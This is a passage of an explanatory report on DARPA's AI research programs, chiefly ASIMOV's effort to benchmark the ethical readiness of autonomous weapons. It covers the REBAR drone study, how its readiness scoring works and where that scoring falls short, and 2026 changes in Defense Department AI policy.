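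Some shrinkage is normal because the team replicated only positive results, and studies that happen to overestimate an effect are more likely to report one. López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, raises the stronger objection that, with typical sample sizes, one original study and one replication often contain too little information for a definite verdict. When he combined each pair of studies using methods that correct for bias in the original, he could reject the hypothesis of no effect in 59.2% to 81.3% of cases. The combined estimates were much closer to the replications than to the originals. Many of the published effects may therefore be real but smaller than reported.

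This also limits how accurate the forecasts can be, because they are scored against the verdicts. PAA describes human experts as "reasonably accurate" at predicting which studies would replicate. They had to beat a coin flip, which would be right about half the time.

The case for automated scoring, SCORE's original purpose, is less settled. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) lists prediction by humans and machines among the project's subjects. But the center opened a public contest for automated methods in 2025 and published the results of a third round in August 2026, as Tyner describes in *Predicting Replicability Challenge*. It would have had less reason to run the contest if SCORE had already produced a dependable algorithm.

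### Mathematical guarantees

I2O's AI Quantified (AIQ) started from the problem that ordinary tests are unreliable. A chatbot may answer a question correctly, then answer differently when someone reorders the words. According to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Quantifying Generative AI in Defense Applications*, AIQ's program manager, Patrick Shafto, believes that only mathematics can guarantee how a system will behave beyond the questions in a test.

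DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024) divides the work into three levels: single problems, classes of problems such as logical reasoning, and the choice of a model design that suits a given class. One tool it suggests is Lipschitz continuity, a limit on how much a function's output can change when its input changes:

|*f*(*x*) − *f*(*y*)| ≤ *L* |*x* − *y*|

If *L* is 2 and two inputs are 0.1 apart, the outputs can differ by at most 0.2. For language, the hard part is defining the distance between inputs, because adding "not" to a sentence changes only one word but should often reverse the answer.

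DARPA's target for individual problems is to predict test results to within 5%. A team could meet that target without proving anything, so it measures forecasting ability more than the ability to provide guarantees. DARPA planned for the first 18-month phase to end in July 2026 and the second in January 2028.

### AI as a co-author in mathematics

After working on the mathematics of AI, I2O started expMath to develop AI that does mathematics. DARPA's *Math + AI = Tomorrow’s breakthroughs* (2025) describes an AI "co-author" that would help mathematicians break a problem into lemmas, smaller results used to build a proof.

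DARPA's *Exponentiating Mathematics (expMath)* (2025) proposes a test in which evaluators remove a lemma from a research paper, and the system must work out what is missing, prove it in a language that a computer can check, and explain the proof in ordinary words. The goal is to solve 90% of problems in a hundredth of the time a graduate student would need. DARPA wanted the tests to cover the fields around three famous problems: the Navier–Stokes equations, the Riemann hypothesis, and P versus NP.

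DARPA assumed that mathematics moves slowly and that AI would need fundamental advances in abstraction, beyond the statistical methods of existing language models, to speed it up. It described current work as aimed at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. DARPA planned to start the program in January 2026. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The same month, the startup Physical Superintelligence used an Anthropic model to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing theory, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026).

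DARPA therefore underestimated how soon AI could do professional mathematics, and probably overestimated how much new theory that would take. Its argument that mathematics advances through understanding, "not mere technical correctness", was stronger. The Riemann proof first appeared as 17 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A computer can check every step, but no mathematician could learn much by reading them all. A 76,000-line version followed within days, and *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed it with his own computer checks. Turning such proofs into ideas that people can reuse is close to what expMath set out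 to do, and it seems more useful now than DARPA's target for speed.

### How AI agents communicate

DSO's MATHBAC program, announced in April 2026, concerns groups of AI agents that do science together. Designers currently decide by trial and error which agents should exchange messages, and when. DARPA's *Mathematics of Boosting Agentic Communication (MATHBAC)* (2026) calls for a theory instead. One suggestion is to treat each agent as a mathematical operator that turns inputs into outputs, and use control theory to predict how a network of agents will behave. First-phase awards are worth up to $2 million each and last 16 months, with an estimated start in September 2026.

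Some teams will work on these exchanges, and others on extracting general principles from data. In two tests, the second group's agents must rediscover a known scientific law using only literature from before its discovery, and then find a law, principle or correlation that nobody knows. DARPA's example of a very ambitious goal is to rediscover the periodic table and then find an equivalent for molecules.

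DARPA will compare the systems with the best scientific AI platform available at the time, so a team cannot succeed just by beating a standard from 2026. Teams must also explain mathematically why their method worked or failed.

The rediscovery test will be hard to run fairly. Teams must show that the literature they give their agents does not contain the law, but DARPA plans to begin with agents already trained. A general-purpose language model was almost certainly trained on text about the periodic table, so if it produces one, evaluators will struggle to tell whether it discovered the pattern or reproduced it from its training data. Searching for an unknown law avoids that problem, but someone will then have to establish that the law is new and true.

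## How does ASIMOV try to measure whether an autonomous weapon is ethically ready?

ASIMOV (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values) is a DARPA program to develop tests that score how well an autonomous weapon follows ethical principles. A team runs the weapon's decision-making software through simulated combat, records what the software does at each step, and grades it. The program does not build weapons or the software that controls them. The Strategic Technology Office (STO), not DSO, issued the solicitation in January 2024 and planned two 12-month phases. CAML and AIQ also assess AI before anyone relies on it, but they focus on whether a system will work rather than whether it should act.

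### The principles and the directive

The tests start from five AI principles that the Defense Department adopted in February 2020, as Lopez reported in *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (2020). The department took them almost unchanged from the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, according to GovCIO Media's *Defense Department Officially Adopts AI Ethics Principles*. The solicitation, DARPA's *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), gives an example of what to check under each principle.

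| Principle | What it requires | DARPA's example, in brief |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | People use judgement and care, and remain responsible for the AI | Operators and the system took due care in the scenario |
| Equitable | The department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias | Developers took such steps |
| Traceable | Staff understand the technology, and auditors can examine its data and methods | Developers used transparent methods and data |
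| Reliable | The AI has well-defined uses, and the department tests it for them | The system can disengage if it misbehaves |
| Governable | The AI does its intended job, and people can shut it down if it misbehaves | The system can detect and avoid unintended consequences |

The first three principles are mostly about people. Simulated missions can't show whether a drone's developers took steps against bias, no matter how many it flies. DARPA did ask for evidence from a system's whole life, including its training, but nearly all the observables it suggests come from the moment of targeting. Its example for "reliable" would fit better under "governable", which already covers disengaging a system that misbehaves. This small slip shows how much choice there is in turning a principle into a measurement.

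ASIMOV is also based on Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), replaced one from 2012. In a letter to the defense secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote that the directive's procedures ensure that weapons work as intended, operate within a limited area, allow people to stop them and withstand enemy manipulation. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision added ethical principles and a flowchart for officials, but no major new limits on developing such weapons. DARPA hoped to give weapons testers a way to quantify these judgements.

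"Military operational values" are the principles, standards and qualities that guide military personnel on operations. DARPA emphasized the commander's intent, meaning what the commander wants the mission to achieve. It limited the tests to military doctrine, the law of war, rules of engagement and "ethical standards that can be enumerated".

### Readiness levels

DARPA modelled the scoring on technology readiness levels. An Autonomy Readiness Level (ARL) would grade a weapon on each ethical principle, so a weapon might score Responsible 5 and Equitable 8. Separate scores are useful because an average could hide a very low one. The teams had to decide how many levels there would be and what each would mean.

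DARPA did not expect ASIMOV to produce a complete scale for every kind of autonomous system. It compared the eventual scale to the US electrical code, where an electrician wiring a shed needs only the parts that apply to that job. ASIMOV covers only autonomous weapons, which DARPA chose as the hardest case.

*Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) proposes a different scheme for military AI, in which a system would have to reach a minimum standard on each of five criteria before full deployment: alignment, justified confidence, governance, data readiness and human readiness. ASIMOV's levels describe a weapon, but DARPA did not specify which levels the weapon would have to reach before it could be used.

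### One strike, step by step

DARPA calls the benchmark the Reference, a scenario an Instance, and the software under test an Approach. The Reference should measure how ethically difficult an Instance is and how well an Approach handles it.

Suppose a commander sends an armed drone to destroy a mobile radar. The drone finds the radar parked 60 metres from a clinic, and three people walk from the clinic towards the radar. This scenario is invented, but the observables (the things that testers record and score) come from DARPA.

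| Stage | Observables | What testers would check here |
|---|---|---|
| Target sensing | Search, detection, identification | Whether the software finds the radar and can tell it from a lorry |
| Context reasoning | Proximity, people, no-strike list, weather | Whether it registers the clinic and the three people |
| Engagement reasoning | Commander's intent, rules of engagement, collateral damage estimate, proportional force | Whether it weighs the radar's importance against the likely harm |
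| Engagement reasoning | Alternatives, ability to disengage, moving to another target | Whether it waits, attacks differently or gives up |

A drone might hold its fire and spare the three people only because it never noticed the radar, so testers can't judge its ethics from the final decision alone. DARPA therefore wanted "test ports", points where testers can read information from inside the software, such as its estimate of the damage. Testers could then judge the software's ethical performance separately from its technical performance. A manufacturer who wants a score therefore has to give them access to at least part of the software.

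DARPA suggested that testers might one day count ethical errors as they count errors in image recognition. Approving a strike the software should have rejected would be a false positive, and rejecting an acceptable one would be a false negative. The teams would then make the scenario harder. For example, they could cut the drone's contact with its commander, change the rules of engagement during the flight, or have enemy soldiers pretend to be civilians.

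### Measuring the benchmark

DARPA set three metrics for the program. They grade the benchmark, not the weapon.

| Metric | DARPA's worked example | Phase 1 target | Phase 2 target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The benchmark can measure 800 of 1,000 scenarios: 80% | 80% | 95% |
| Repeatability | 30 of 50 similar scenarios get the same scores: 60% | 68% | 95% |
| Compactness | 40 inputs do the work of 100: 100/40 = 2.5 | None | Not yet set |

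In the repeatability example, a benchmark would score 100% even if it wrongly gave the drone top marks for care in all 50 versions of the radar scenario. DARPA's formal definition is stricter, because it counts how often the benchmark returns the "correct level". DARPA's definition of coverage leaves unclear whether the answer must be correct. It counts a scenario as covered if the benchmark measures it "correctly, or without outputting an error", and a program can run without an error and still give the wrong answer.

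A high repeatability target could also do some harm, because a team under pressure to reach 95% has a reason to make its benchmark less sensitive to small changes in a scenario. Moving a bystander a few metres, for example, might be trivial, or it might change whether the strike is lawful.

A smaller benchmark is supposed to be more practical, since few testers could collect 100 inputs for every weapon. But it needs to keep only 90% of the phase 1 coverage, so a team that had just reached 80% could drop to 72%, even though the phase 2 target for coverage is 95%. Dropping the inputs that matter least on average may also be a mistake, because an input such as whether anyone is trying to surrender will be irrelevant in most scenarios but decisive in a few.

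All of this depends on what determines the correct level. DARPA lists "ground truth" as part of each performer's own benchmark, alongside the test data and the observables. In phase 1 the performers also generated the scenario data and proposed the algorithms to test, the kind of overlap that DARPA had set out to avoid in SAIL-ON. A government team evaluates the benchmarks and can supply its own scenarios and algorithms, which helps, but the team, like the performers, has no authoritative source for the right answers to moral questions.

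In the Moment, an I2O program, started from the premise that sometimes there is no right answer. Its main example was emergency triage, where experienced medics may disagree about whom to treat first. Researchers tried to measure how closely an algorithm's choices matched those of people whom others trust to make such decisions. This avoids having to specify the morally right answers, but deciding which people to match is difficult, and an algorithm that matches them will share their mistakes. ASIMOV, by contrast, can in principle mark a trusted officer's decision as wrong.

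### The teams and their advisers

DARPA (2024) announced seven performers that December: CoVar, Kitware, Lockheed Martin, RTX Technology Research Center, Saab, Systems & Technology Research, and the University of New South Wales (UNSW) in Australia. Saab leads its team with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and UNSW (2025) is working with Arizona State University.

An ELSI (ethical, legal and societal implications) group advises the teams. Its members comment on how the teams break values down into measurements, assess the simulated scenes, and review how the software performed "from a human vantage point". DARPA wanted them to bring in views from outside military values. The solicitation gives the group no power to stop anything, although DARPA planned to agree the final definition of compactness with it. DARPA's announcement calls the advisers "diverse stakeholders" without naming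 them, so outsiders can't judge how independent they are.

DARPA promised that the work would be public and said it intended to open the tools to everyone. The earlier solicitation, however, stated that teams would probably need permission to publish. It is also unclear whether DARPA funded the optional second phase. If the contracts began around the time of the announcement and ran for the full 24 months, the program would be finishing about now, but there seems to be no public information on whether it has.

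### A drone that ignored bystanders

The most detailed public result appears to come from Kitware's team. *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that scores a simulated drone on the five principles. The paper acknowledges DARPA funding but does not mention ASIMOV. The work is almost certainly part of ASIMOV, since it uses ARLs and test ports, and *Duality AI Partners with Two Teams* (Military Embedded Systems, 2025) identifies the supplier of REBAR's simulator as an ASIMOV partner.

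They divided the five principles into 43 key attributes, then into 121 values, actions and behaviours, and finally into 135 observables. Each observable has a difficulty from 0 to 100, which depends on the scene, and the drone either passes or fails. The score for a group of observables is the difficulty of the easiest one that the drone passed. A second number, called confidence, is the share that it passed. In their worked example, the drone runs the same test twice:

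| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Observable with difficulty 30 | Pass | Fail |
| Observable with difficulty 50 | Pass | Pass |
| Observable with difficulty 80 | Pass | Pass |
| Score | 30 | 50 |
| Confidence | 100% | 67% |

The drone did worse in run 2 but got a higher score, because the failed observable no longer pulled the score down. Its average over both runs is 40, with 83% confidence. If it had passed everything in both runs, it would have scored 30 with 100% confidence. Diller and colleagues chose this method to track success and failure separately, and it works if everyone reads both numbers. But a "readiness level" that rises when the weapon fails is likely to mislead people, especially a busy official who sees only the level.

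In the main test, the drone had to search an area and report targets such as a mobile radar. The team generated 215 configurations, varying the direction of approach, the concealment, and the density and closeness of civilians. The drone classified bystanders and enemies well and usually accomplished its mission. But it did badly when it had to refrain from marking targets near bystanders, even in configurations rated low in difficulty. Diller and colleagues concluded that nobody should deploy it where civilians are likely to be.

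DARPA wanted this kind of result, since an ordinary test of whether the drone found its targets would have missed the problem. The problem was also fairly easy to catch, because it was probably a missing feature rather than a subtle error of judgement. The conditions the paper lists for engaging a target concern how confidently and consistently the drone has recognised it, and none concerns who is standing nearby.

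The difficulty ratings are also questionable. In the paper's example for spotting vehicles, they depend on rain, fog, altitude and time of day. These factors affect how well the drone can see rather than how ethically difficult its decision is, even though DARPA had said that ASIMOV was about how weapons reason, not how well they detect objects. Each scene is also rated by its easiest factor, so a scene with the thickest fog but no rain would rate only 10 out of 100. This avoids overstating the drone's ability when it passes, but some failures at "low" difficulty may have happened in hard scenes.

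Diller and colleagues acknowledge that breaking the principles down takes a lot of expert labour. They also can't measure in simulation whether a physical kill switch works or how the hardware resists tampering, both of which affect whether a weapon is governable.

### What changed in 2026

In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Defense Department, issued a new AI strategy. "Gone are the days of equitable AI," said the secretary, Pete Hegseth, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. He redefined responsible AI as truthful output and a focus on warfighting. He was objecting to diversity policy, but the 2020 principle concerns unintended bias, which can be a military defect. For example, software is biased in this sense if it mistakes farmers with tools for fighters more often in one region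 than in another.

The department does not seem to have formally withdrawn the five principles. But S.4697, a bill in the U.S. Congress, defines them "as in effect on January 1, 2025", which suggests its drafters thought they might change. Hegseth's memo also ordered benchmarks for "model objectivity", according to the R Street Institute's *Tech leader*, but objectivity may be no easier to score than ethics.

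The directive is under revision. On 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to update it. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) reported that the update was still pending in late July, and no new text seems to have become public since. The memorandum requires AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Reliability carries over from the old principles, and controllability is close to "governable". The memorandum also keeps commanders accountable, but its four requirements include nothing like "equitable". A benchmark built on the five principles may therefore need reworking before the department would adopt it.

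Gallego warned that a hurried rewrite could weaken testing and lead to friendly-fire or civilian deaths. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for a broader definition that would count the software that selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. ASIMOV would suit that change well because its teams already score the software rather than the aircraft.

### Objections and replies

Timothy Klausutis, ASIMOV's program manager, conceded the most basic objection to the program in DARPA's announcement: "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible." He added that quantifying ethics is harder than ethics itself, but argued that the stakes are too high not to try and that even a partial failure would help others ask better questions. A stronger reply is that a benchmark can be useful without settling every moral question if it catches some weapons that nobody should use, as the Kitware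 team's did.

Other critics object to the wider idea of responsible military AI rather than to ASIMOV in particular. The political theorist Elke Schwarz argued in a 2026 essay that complying with the law is not the same as acting ethically. Her argument applies to much of ASIMOV, which mostly tests against doctrine, the law of war and rules of engagement. DARPA let teams add their own principles and brought in advisers from outside the military, which partly addresses her objection. It also suggested that teams consider the ethics of going to war at all, but it is hard to see how a drone's software could be tested on that, so a weapon could get a perfect score even if it were used in an unjust war.

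The January strategy requires contracts for AI services to allow "any lawful use", Defense One (2026) reported. When Anthropic refused to remove safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon took "coercive actions" against the company, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. If legality is the only limit, an ethical score can measure only how well a weapon obeys the law.

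In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) draws on his experience as a US Army Ranger in Afghanistan to argue that AI computes but does not judge. In 2009 he authorised his men to fire when all the reports agreed, and two Rangers were wounded. He thinks autonomous weapons may work in the open sky or at sea, but not in close ground combat, where a child crouching by a road could be playing, hurt or planting a bomb. ASIMOV's scenarios of increasing difficulty could in principle show where that boundary lies. His story also points to a gap in the program, since none of its three metrics includes a comparison with people. A weapon's score means little unless we know how often a careful officer would get the same scenario wrong.

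The worry that a score will make autonomous weapons respectable seems the hardest to answer, because DARPA partly wants that outcome. It argued in the solicitation that technologies such as Bluetooth needed standards before they could spread, and that similar standards would be critical to "wider acceptance of autonomy". A low score could count against a weapon, but ASIMOV does not require anyone to act on one. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the Pentagon's position is that responsibility lies with the operator and the chain of command, not the software. A commander who has seen a high score may find it easier to trust the weapon, but will still be responsible for what it does.
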